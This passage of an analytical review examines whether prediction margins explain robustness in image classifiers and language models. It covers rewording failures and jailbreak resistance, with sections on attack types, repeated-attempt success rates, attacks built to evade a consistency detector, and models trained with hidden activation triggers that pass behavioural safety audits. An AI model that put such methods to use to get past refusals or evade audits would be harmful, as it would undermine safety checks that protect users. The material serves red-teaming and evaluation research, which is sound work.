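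Perturbed copies can still be useful if the tester averages their predictions instead of counting disagreements. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, the average confidence across flipped and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for top probability.

Stable predictions can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to the image. Kalita and Singh removed 98 per cent of the training images of birds and cats from CIFAR-10. The classifier then labelled these animals correctly only 9 per cent of the time, but its predictions for them stayed the same under 82 per cent of the perturbations. It had learned that birds and cats were rare and consistently assigned them other labels.

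### Where consistency helps: noisy and attacked images

Consistency did add information when something had inflated the classifier's confidence. On images with added noise, top probability exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blurring was the most useful perturbation on these images, with an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so predictions that depended on the noise tend to change, while those that depended on the object tend to stay the same. Correct and wrong predictions with the same logits therefore respond differently to blurring, which violates the redundancy condition.

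To use this, testers need labelled examples of similar noise. Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence in a regression, which gained 0.13 AUROC when they fitted it to the same type of noise but only 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images.

Attacked images break the condition in a similar way. PGD gives the wrong label a very high probability, but a slight blur or compression can undo the change it makes to the image. Under an attack that changed each pixel value by less than 1 per cent of its range, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for top probability. Kalita and Singh predicted this advantage before running the experiment.

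The comparison makes the consistency score look somewhat better than it should. An AUROC of 0.37 is worse than chance because attacked images are usually more confident than clean ones, so a detector that flagged high confidence would score 0.63. With pixel changes of up to 3 per cent, that reversed detector would score 0.98, while the consistency score would reach only 0.73. An attacker could probably defeat the reversed detector by stopping as soon as the label changed.

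An attacker who knows about the consistency check can also defeat it, but changes the classifier's label much less often. Kalita and Singh ran an attack, with pixel changes of up to 1.6 per cent, designed both to change the label and to keep the new label stable under the six perturbations. The AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.09, but only 6 per cent of these attacks changed the label, compared with 98 per cent without the stability goal. They tried only one such objective, so a better attack might defeat the check and still change the label often.

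### Effective robustness adjusts for accuracy, not margin

Comparisons between whole classifiers often adjust for accuracy on ordinary images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example in which one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on a new set of images and another's falls from 90 to 76. The second model is still ahead on the new images but has lost far more. They call ordinary accuracy a confounder in this comparison and define effective robustness as

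$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the new images} - \beta(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new images that a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to have. They estimate $\beta$ by fitting a straight line to the results of standard models, after converting both accuracies to log-odds. If standard models typically fell from 80 to 70 per cent and from 90 to 80, the first model in the example would have an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4.

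Taori and colleagues applied this to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of ImageNet almost perfectly, and most methods meant to improve robustness raised accuracy little above that prediction. Some models trained on far more data did better, by up to 2.1 points. Effective robustness on the new photographs was almost uncorrelated with robustness to attacks (−0.05) and weakly correlated with robustness to synthetic changes such as noise and blur (0.24).

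A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy on the same images falls. On sets of similar video frames, where each model was scored on its worst frame in each set, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of one common architecture on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. These models did better than expected only because their ordinary accuracy was so low. When a training method changes ordinary accuracy, that accuracy is a mediator, not a confounder, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images.

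The choice of ordinary test set can reverse which models look more robust. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models looked more robust when they adjusted for accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when they adjusted for accuracy on YFCC images. Each group looked better when the adjustment used images unlike its training data, because its low accuracy on those images lowered the accuracy expected of it on shifted images.

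Shi and colleagues propose adjusting for accuracy on both test sets at once. In a similar comparison between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the adjustment reduced the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one set of new images from 3.9 points to 0.6. It also shrank the large gains that earlier studies reported for CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions.

None of these adjustments holds the margin fixed. Two models can have the same accuracy and very different margins, so a difference in effective robustness could still come from the margins. Stability under mild changes also does not reliably predict effective robustness. Across 13 models, Kalita and Singh found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the consistency score and effective robustness, but it fell to 0.19 when they removed one badly calibrated model and refitted the line using log-odds.

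## Do language models fail on reworded questions because their answers were close calls?

Of the questions a language model first answers correctly, it is much more likely to get the ones with small margins wrong after rewording. But the margin can't be the whole explanation, because one rewording of a question may change the answer while another doesn't, even though both start from the same margin. The rewordings differ in how far, and in which direction, they move the model's internal state.

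### Margin as a predictor of failure

Hu and colleagues reworded 500 questions from the MMLU exam using six published methods. Two of the methods turned sentences into clefts (such as "It was Newton who..." or "What Newton did was..."), and another added a red herring. They tested two language models and counted a failure when a model answered the original question correctly but the reworded one incorrectly.

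| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first answered correctly | 399 | 428 |
| Rewordings tested | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Failures | 193 (8.1%) | 185 (7.2%) |
| AUROC of the margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC of margin, displacement and growth | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The last row adds two measurements from inside the network, displacement and growth. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the state, and the final layer computes the logits from it. Displacement is the distance between the states for the original and the reworded question, measured at layer 52 of 64 in Qwen. Growth is the displacement at layer 54 divided by the displacement at layer 52. For Gemma, the two layers were 38 and 45 of 60. Hu and colleagues combined the three numbers in a logistic regression and tested it on questions and a kind of rewording that they had not used to fit it.

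The improvement over the margin is large, but it comes from late in the network. Halfway through Qwen, displacement alone had an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than chance, and adding it to the margin raised the AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.870. By layer 54, the answer may already be largely determined, so a large displacement there could partly be the failure itself, measured a few layers before the output. Hu and colleagues also chose these layers because they predicted best on the same benchmark, so 0.953 is probably somewhat too high.

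Some of the failures may have been reasonable responses to a changed question. In an AI-assisted check of 600 rewordings, the reviewers rejected every example of three of the six kinds, including both kinds of cleft, because they didn't clearly preserve the task. Excluding the rejected rewordings barely changed the AUROC of the predictions, which was 0.957 on all the checked rewordings of questions Qwen had answered correctly and 0.953 on those that passed, although only 19 of those that passed were failures.

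Other disturbances show the same pattern. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, gave six models French questions with typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes. They sorted the answers into four bands by the gap between the top two probabilities, and the band with the smallest gaps had the most changes from right to wrong. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), small token margins predicted flips caused by shortcuts in how a server processes requests, with an AUROC of 0.89.

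### Comparing rewordings of the same question

Qwen answered 306 questions correctly under all six rewordings and one question under none of them. Conditional logistic regression, which cancels out the margin, can use only the other 92, where Qwen was correct under some rewordings but not others.

An increase of one standard deviation in displacement, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of failure by 2.54. The same increase in growth multiplied them by 5.46. For a rewording with a 20 per cent chance of failure, the increase in displacement would raise the chance to 39 per cent, and the increase in growth would raise it to 58 per cent.

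The 92 questions gave 625 pairs, each with a failed and a successful rewording of the same question. The failed rewording had the larger displacement in 68 per cent of pairs, the larger growth in 78 per cent, and the larger sum of the two (after standardising them) in 81 per cent. The type of rewording alone would have identified the failure in 62 per cent of pairs. So the size of the disturbance matters when a question's answer is close enough for some rewordings to fail and others to succeed.

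### Do the predictions hold for new questions?

On the ReClor reading questions, the margin alone (AUROC 0.956) beat the three-part score that Hu and colleagues had fitted to MMLU (0.926). A second version of the score, which replaced the growth with the displacement at layer 54, reached 0.978.

The two scores contain the same information, since the displacement at layer 54 is the displacement at layer 52 times the growth. They differ only in how the regression combines the numbers, and Hu and colleagues devised the second version for Qwen after seeing the first one's result. There are also only 15 failures, so if one fell from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUROC would drop by 0.033, which is more than the gap in AUROC between the margin and either score. The ReClor results therefore don't show whether the internal measurements add anything to the margin.

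The original score also overestimated the risk, predicting an average failure rate of 10.0 per cent when the true rate was 2.5 per cent. A score can rank rewordings well and still greatly misestimate how many will fail.

A larger test used 241 new MMLU questions. An automated search produced about 25,700 rewordings, and Hu and colleagues selected some with high and some with low predicted risk before seeing any of the model's answers to them. The model failed on 20.0 per cent of the rewordings in the final high-risk group and 2.5 per cent of those in the low-risk group. Across all 4,335 rewordings tested, the three-part score had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.740 for the margin.

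This comparison puts the margin at somewhat of a disadvantage. The search picked both high-risk and low-risk rewordings of every question, and the margin is the same for all rewordings of a question, so it couldn't be used to separate the two groups. The margin would probably perform better on rewordings chosen at random.

Rewording seems to affect margins much as rounding errors do, with no strong tendency to raise or lower them. In one set of 357 ReClor rewordings, 160 raised the correct answer's margin, 154 lowered it without causing an error, and 11 caused errors. If so, most failures should come from answers with small margins.

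### Why the direction of the displacement matters

Two displacements of the same size can have opposite effects on the margin. Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers and the margin equals the first. Changing the state by (−3, 0) lowers the margin by 3 logits, changing it by (3, 0) raises the margin by 3, and changing it by (0, 3) leaves the margin the same.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the direction of a change in Qwen's state matters by editing that state during a run. For 72 failed rewordings, they moved the layer-54 state halfway back to its value for the original question. This raised the correct answer's margin by 2.2 logits on average and corrected 51 per cent of the failures. Random changes of the same size raised the margin by 0.01 logits and corrected 3 per cent.

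Moving the state back also shrinks the displacement, however, so this experiment doesn't separate direction from distance. Another one does. Let $\delta_{52}$ and $\delta_{54}$ be the displacements at the two layers, written as vectors. The later one splits into a part along the earlier one and a part $r$ at right angles to it:

$$\delta_{54} = (1+q)\,\delta_{52} + r$$

By Pythagoras, the growth $G$ satisfies

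$$G^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the length of $r$ divided by the length of $\delta_{52}$. Turning $r$ to point in a different sideways direction therefore changes neither the displacement nor the growth.

For 44 questions with both a failed and a successful rewording, Hu and colleagues replaced the sideways direction in the failed run with the one from the successful run. This corrected 33 of the failures (75 per cent). Random sideways directions, turned by the same angle, corrected about 39 per cent, which suggests that the original direction was unusually harmful and that almost any replacement would have helped. The reverse swap made 34 per cent of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1 per cent for random directions. A repeat on ReClor gave similar results but had only seven usable questions.

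There doesn't seem to be one harmful direction common to all questions. On 250 new ReClor questions, Hu and colleagues restored the output of a single component in layer 54 to its value for the original wording. This edit corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random edits corrected none. But the edit had no clear average benefit across all the questions that the model had first answered correctly. In an earlier set of questions, it had also undone the effect of rewordings that helped.

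They then rotated the answer options through four orders and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in every order before rewording. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. So a failure depends on the whole prompt, including which letter the correct answer has. A tester who tries only one order may conclude that a question is safe, or that a rewording is harmful, when another order would give the opposite result.

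### Does robustness simply follow from being good at the task?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues argue that models become robust to rewording on whatever tasks they master. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question appeared in 24 versions, one for every combination of two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of meaningless clutter in the prompt and two sampling temperatures. They counted a question as robust only if all 24 answers agreed.

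Accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variation in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent, 81 to 94 per cent of questions were robust. To show that this robustness was more than a side effect of high accuracy, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared it with a random baseline. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of answering each version correctly would answer all 24 correctly with probability 0.97²⁴, or 48 per cent.

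But the baseline also assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 94 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and guesses on the other 6 per cent. Its accuracy is still 97 per cent, but it answers about 94 per cent of the questions consistently. It beats the baseline by 46 points only because its uncertainty is concentrated in a few questions. Margins could therefore explain the results, since easier datasets may have fewer close calls.

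The study can't test that explanation because it recorded no logits, probabilities or other measure of confidence. Some of its results do show that models with similar accuracy can differ in stability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78 per cent of questions and the smaller on 56 per cent.

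Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite published scores for 14 models on FinQA, a set of questions about financial tables. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4 per cent, and the highest robustness score, 0.63. The robustness score measures how little a model's marks vary between versions, so a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score. The correlation between accuracy and robustness on FinQA is −0.11 with this model included and 0.61 without it.

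*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates the effect of confidence from that of accuracy. It changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and tested whether the gap between the top two probabilities in the original order predicted which answers would change. Among questions that a model got wrong in every order, accuracy is always zero, so it can't explain why some answers changed and others didn't. The gap still predicted which of these answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.760. The gap also distinguished answers that changed from those that didn't at low, middle and high levels of accuracy.

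Models also differ more than the claim that mastery makes them robust would suggest. In *PSF-Med* (2026), flip rates under paraphrasing varied 11-fold between models answering questions about medical images on the same benchmark. Paraphrasing also doesn't always do less damage on easier questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 10 points on the easier of two sets of science questions, compared with 6 to 7 points for both models tested on the harder set.

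### Is there a measure of stability that confidence misses?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, argue that a high probability can hide an unstable internal state. They propose the Token Constraint Bound, which estimates how far the model's final state can move before the output probabilities change by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Each token $i$ has an output vector $w_i$, and its logit is the dot product of $w_i$ with the state. With $p_i$ as the token's probability and $\mu$ as the probability-weighted average of the output vectors, the bound is

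$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2}}$$

The bound does include the distances between output vectors, which the probabilities don't. When Liu and colleagues moved the vectors of competing tokens closer together or further apart while holding the probabilities fixed, the bound changed in the direction they expected for 90 per cent of prompts. But this result follows largely from the formula and doesn't show that the bound predicts flips.

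A case with only two tokens shows how it relates to the margin. If the top token has probability $p$ and the two output vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)\,d}$$

With two tokens, $p$ depends only on the margin $m$, so at a given $d$ the bound and the margin rank predictions in the same order. The smallest change in the state that produces a tie is $m/d$, the same formula as the distance to a linear classifier's boundary. The table compares the bound with $m/d$, using $\varepsilon = 1$, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and $d = 1$.

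| Margin (logits) | Token Constraint Bound | Smallest change that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 10 | about 15,600 | 10 |

At a margin of zero, even a tiny perturbation can change the output, but the bound is still 2.8. The bound comes from a linear approximation that holds only for small changes, and a tolerance of 1 is not small for probabilities. Liu and colleagues use the bound only to compare predictions, and it shouldn't be read as a distance within which the output is sure to stay the same.

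With many tokens, the bound can rank predictions differently from the margin, but the difference doesn't help predict flips. If a model splits its probability equally among *n* tokens whose output vectors are equally far from their average, the margin is zero and the bound grows with the square root of *n*. The bound would be ten times as large for 10,000 tokens as for 100. The probabilities are harder to change with 10,000 tokens because each is tiny, but the top choice is no more secure.

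This seems to have happened in practice. Across 309 varied prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, the bound correlated at 0.95 with how widely the model spread its probability and at −0.40 with the margin. Across 360 prompts on which the model was confident, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.62, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also reported the bound and the margin for each of eight prompts for one maths problem. The rank correlation between bound and margin is 0.90. The prompt with the largest bound, about 49,450, also had the largest margin, 11.3 logits, and its answer was wrong.

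Liu and colleagues also used the bound to choose prompts. These prompts had a worst-case accuracy of 65 per cent under small changes, compared with 40 per cent for prompts chosen by the probability of the correct answer. They did not test prompts chosen by margin. In a related experiment on ambiguous MMLU questions, the improved prompts also raised the average margin from 1.5 to 4.0 logits, though Liu and colleagues call these figures illustrative. The larger margins could account for the extra robustness. The bound differs from probability, as Liu and colleagues say, but they haven't shown that it predicts flips better than the margin does.

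### Comparing a meaningful change with a neutral one

When a model's answer is a close call, any edit to the prompt might flip it. This is a problem because testers often change one detail, such as a patient's gender, and treat any flip as evidence that the model is sensitive to that detail. In *Compared to What? Baselines and Metrics for Counterfactual Prompting*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose a control in which they make a neutral edit to the same prompt and count flips again. This doesn't require measuring the margin, because both edits start from the same one.

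On 919 medical exam cases, swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1 per cent. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the first figure would look like strong evidence that the model's diagnoses depend on gender, but the gender swaps flipped only 0.8 percentage points more. If we treat the two sets of flips as independent, the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 points, so a modest effect of gender remains possible.

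The neutral edit has to be about as large as the meaningful one. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5 to 60 per cent, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6 to 14 per cent. So they matched the lengths of the edits when they re-examined an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. The meaningful edits had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, all involving emotionally expressive language and the smaller of two models.

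Rerunning the same prompt would have been too lenient a control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those showed no more than paraphrasing did. Comparing against paraphrases can still detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

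In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in questions about cause and effect with symbols such as X1 and X2. On questions about the effects of an intervention, this lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across five models. As a control, they used similar questions that already contained made-up words, instead of a neutral edit, and the average change on these was close to zero. The loss therefore seems to come from removing familiar words rather than from the symbols being awkward to read. Answers that flipped also lost two to five times as much confidence as those that stayed correct, but Yu and Zhou did not compare answers with the same starting confidence.

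Paraphrase baselines have two weaknesses. A paraphrase that changes the meaning raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. Equal flip rates can also hide a bias in direction, since paraphrases might flip answers both ways while gender swaps always push them the same way.

Yang and colleagues found a bias that barely showed up in flip rates. They showed models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but for the larger model it flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few were close enough to zero for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. If the log-odds were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 17, that shift would flip only about 1.2 per cent of answers.

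## Does jailbreak resistance mostly reflect how strongly a model prefers to refuse?

A model's preference for refusing helps predict which jailbreaks will fail, but it is still unclear how much of the difference in resistance between models comes from that preference. Most of the evidence uses margins measured after an attack had already changed them. Resistance also depends on how far an attack moves the model, which can differ greatly between two models that refuse equally often.

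### The refusal margin of a whole reply

An attack success rate depends on a judge, usually another language model, that decides which replies count as harmful compliance. For the refusal margin, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give a definition that covers complete replies. For a request $x$, a refusal $y'$ and a helpful answer $y$, the margin is

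$$m = \log p(y' \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

A first-token margin can mislead even when the first word seems to show whether the model will refuse. Suppose a chatbot opens 90 per cent of its replies with "Sorry" and 10 per cent with "Sure", which is a first-token margin of 2.2 logits. If it helps in all of the "Sure" replies and a third of the "Sorry" replies, it complies 40 per cent of the time, and the margin for refusal over whole replies is only 0.4 logits. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes such mixed replies, which begin with a refusal or a disclaimer but still include harmful material.

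Measuring the output margin at the first token can also make a model look less safe than it is. Park and colleagues found that in 40 per cent of failed jailbreaks, the margin favoured compliance before the first token but favoured refusal when averaged over the reply.

### How the margin changes during a reply

Park and colleagues tracked the margin token by token in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested three kinds of attack: a conversation that gradually normalises the subject, an automatically optimised string of text, and a fictional frame. They ran 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack, and the judge classed 39.6 per cent of the 720 replies as successful jailbreaks.

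The table shows how well several measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones.

| Measurement | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| How soon refusal first takes the lead | 0.784 |
| Average margin over the whole reply | 0.758 |
| Refusal keywords in the reply | 0.748 |
| Thirteen features of the margin's path, combined | 0.826 |

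The margin is a moderately good predictor of whether a jailbreak succeeds. But by the fifth token a model may already have begun to refuse, in which case the measurement is partly detecting the outcome. Searching the finished reply for refusal keywords worked almost as well. The pooled figures also combine very different results. For the first five tokens, the AUROC ranged from 0.520 for one attack on Qwen to 0.964 for one on Llama, though the Llama figure is based on only five successful attacks.

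More importantly, all these margins come from attacked prompts, so they indicate how close the model was to complying after the attack. A tester would need the margin on the same request without the attack to find out how much protection a large starting margin gives.

Raw margins don't correctly rank even attacks on the same model by success rate. In Mistral, compliance led refusal before the first token by an average of 4.5 logits under the conversation attack and 3.0 under the fictional frame, but the conversation attack succeeded on 5 per cent of requests and the fictional frame on 80 per cent.

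Park and colleagues checked whether more general properties of the logits could explain their results. The average scores of the refusal words and the compliance words had a correlation of 0.979, because both follow the overall level of the logits. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. Across 11 of the 12 combinations, the average margin had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for refusal words alone and 0.518 for compliance words alone.

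On 60 Llama replies, the margin scored 0.932, compared with 0.898 for entropy and 0.441 for the overall size of the logits, two statistics unrelated to refusal. The size of the logits is therefore unlikely to explain the margin's result. The comparison doesn't rule out general uncertainty as an explanation, because entropy scored nearly as high and few of the 60 attacks succeeded.

Two models can fail at similar rates but in different ways. The fictional frame succeeded on 55.0 per cent of requests to Llama and 58.3 per cent to Qwen. Park and colleagues scored successful attacks on a scale where 0 is the average for all attacked harmful requests and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same format. In Llama, these attacks scored 0.35 before the first token and 0.84 during the reply, so the model was writing almost as it would for a harmless request. In Qwen, they scored 0.14 and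 0.31, which Park and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

The margin depends on a request's format as well as its content. In one experiment, every reply was cut off if refusal had not become the more likely response within five tokens. This lowered the attack success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent. It stopped no plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46 per cent of harmless requests written in an attack's format.

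### Why repeated attempts depend on the spread

If each attempt at a jailbreak independently succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$.

Suppose a tester has two sets of harmful requests, and in both sets a single attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time on average. In the even set, every request has a 2 per cent chance of success. In the uneven set, a tenth of the requests have a 19.1 per cent chance and the rest have a 0.1 per cent chance.

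| | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Requests broken within 100 attempts | 87% | 19% |

In the uneven set, the attacker soon breaks nearly all the weak requests, but even 100 attempts break only about a tenth of the others. The refusal margin, calculated as the log-odds of refusing, is 3.9 logits for every request in the even set. In the uneven set, it is 1.4 for the weak requests and 6.9 for the rest. Testing each request only once would not reveal this difference between the sets.

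Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, builds a statistical model of such attacks around a barrier for each request. The barrier $E$ is minus the logarithm of the average success probability of one attempt. At a success probability of 1 per cent, the barrier is 4.61 and the log-odds of refusing are 4.60. When success is rare, the barrier is therefore almost the same as the refusal margin that remains under attack. Since $p = e^{-E}$ and $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$ for small $p$, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is roughly

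$$\text{average over requests of } e^{-N e^{-E}}$$

After $N$ attempts, the model has usually complied at least once if a request's barrier is well below $\ln N$, and has usually refused every time if the barrier is well above it. For 100 attempts, $\ln N$ is 4.6, and for 10,000 it is 9.2.

In Biroli's model, barriers roughly follow a normal distribution, so the result depends on their spread as well as their average. Gemma 2 9B had an average barrier of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 0.69, while Llama 3.1 8B had an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.89. With those values, about 14 per cent of requests to Llama would succeed on more than half of attempts, and about 16 per cent on fewer than one in 100. For Gemma, the figures are below 0.1 per cent and about 1 per cent. Llama would look weaker in a test with one attempt per request, but it would refuse more requests on all 100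 attempts in a longer test. These figures don't rank the two products, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the random disturbance for each model to get comparable success rates.

Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 disturbed copies of each of 400 requests, then used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 copies. For two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

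However, the barriers depend heavily on the judge. On the same replies, one automated judge flagged 4.4 per cent as unsafe and another flagged 0.3 per cent. A human audit found that only 14 per cent of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79 per cent of those flagged by the second. Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe replies, independently each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 100 attempts that all produce safe replies.

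### The Resilience Gap

Some resistance tests subtract the unsafe replies that a model gives without any attack. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls the result the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{unsafe rate under attack} - \text{unsafe rate at baseline}$$

Maple and colleagues measured jailbreak resistance in eight open-weight models, using 264 requests from 11 hazard categories and 11 attacks. The rate of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 per cent at baseline to 18.65 per cent under attack.

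The gap adjusts for the baseline rate but not for the margin. An attack that lowers the refusal margin by 1 logit raises the log-odds of an unsafe reply by 1, but its effect on the gap depends on the starting margin.

| Unsafe at baseline | Unsafe after the log-odds rise by 1 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |

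Two of the benchmark's categories show this on a small scale. The unsafe rate rose from 7.29 to 16.87 per cent for sex-related crimes and from 8.85 to 20.45 per cent for non-violent crimes. The log-odds rose by almost the same amount in both, 0.95 and 0.97, but the rates rose by 9.6 and 11.6 percentage points.

Violent crimes had the lowest baseline rate of unsafe replies, 1.56 per cent, and the largest gap, 15.1 points. The log-odds rose by about 2.5 for violent crimes and 0.6 for intellectual property, so the difference between these categories isn't just an effect of measuring in percentage points. The estimate of that difference is imprecise, though, because the violent crimes baseline is only three unsafe replies out of 192. Maple and colleagues suggest that the hazards systems refuse most often simply have the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass.

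Categories with lower compliance rates on plain requests also tend to have lower rates under attack, but the link is loose. Across the 11 categories, the correlation between the two rates is 0.50, so the baseline rate accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the rate under attack. Chance variation in the baseline rates probably weakens this correlation.

Three systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations that their data can't distinguish. A system may fail to understand a disguised request, or it may recognise the disguise and refuse because of it. The automated judges may also fail to decode a disguised reply. Of these, only the second would mean that the attack had increased the system's preference for refusing.

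Averaging over attacks also keeps the gap small. Role-play attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for attacks that encoded the request or slightly altered its text. A system could have a negative gap overall and still be vulnerable to one kind of attack.

The choice of requests also narrowed the range of margins. From about 12,000 candidates, Maple and colleagues kept those that drew unsafe replies from at least two of 12 systems, then favoured the ones that most systems handled safely. This excluded requests that every system refused, which probably had some of the largest refusal margins.

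The automated judges' error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. On replies that people had labelled, the judges missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At those rates, they would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of the benchmark's replies, but they flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack. The labelled replies must therefore have been harder to judge.

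### How training moves the refusal margin

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. Chen and colleagues proved that, under a stated condition, a training step on harmful requests raises the refusal margin on such a harmless request. The argument has three steps:

1. The training loss for a reply is minus its log-probability. The refusal margin is therefore the loss for the helpful answer minus the loss for the refusal.
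2. A training step on harmful requests changes the model's weights by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the average gradient of the loss on those requests and $\eta$ is the learning rate.
3. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients for refusing and for answering the harmless request. For a small step, the margin changes by about

$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot g$$

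The margin rises if $g$ is more closely aligned with $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$. This means that training the model to refuse a harmful request has to resemble training it to refuse a harmless request more than training it to answer one. The proof requires a somewhat stricter condition, that this difference in alignment comes mainly from the few directions that dominate training on harmful requests.

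Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in the gradients of Llama 2 7B Chat. The original model complied with only 26.5 per cent of a difficult set of harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples, including 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, raised this to 66.0 per cent. A method designed to reduce the overlap between the gradients, and to separate the model's internal states for the two kinds of request, raised it to 77.0 per cent. All three versions scored 96 per cent on a set of 100 harmful requests.

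These compliance rates are consistent with the proof, but they don't directly measure the shift in the margin. They show that training can greatly change how often a model refuses harmless requests without changing its safety score. Where training enlarges the refusal margin on harmful requests, the margin mediates the training's effect on jailbreak resistance.

### Can equally safe models differ internally?

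Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built models that behave safely but are easy to disturb. They trained altered versions of three small chat models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when the researchers added a particular small vector to the activations at a middle layer. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests certify and what such interventions reveal.

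The ordinary tests showed no consistent sign of a problem. On 60 direct harmful requests, the altered versions complied no more often than the originals. On 15 simple jailbreak prompts, the altered Llama and Qwen models did worse than their originals, and the altered Gemma model did better. A classifier trained to detect harmful compliance from the original model's activations worked equally well on both versions.

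Jiang and colleagues then searched each model for a small disturbance at the middle layer that would make it comply. They limited the search to disturbances the size of the trained vector but did not give it access to the vector itself.

| Model | Original complied | Altered version complied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% |

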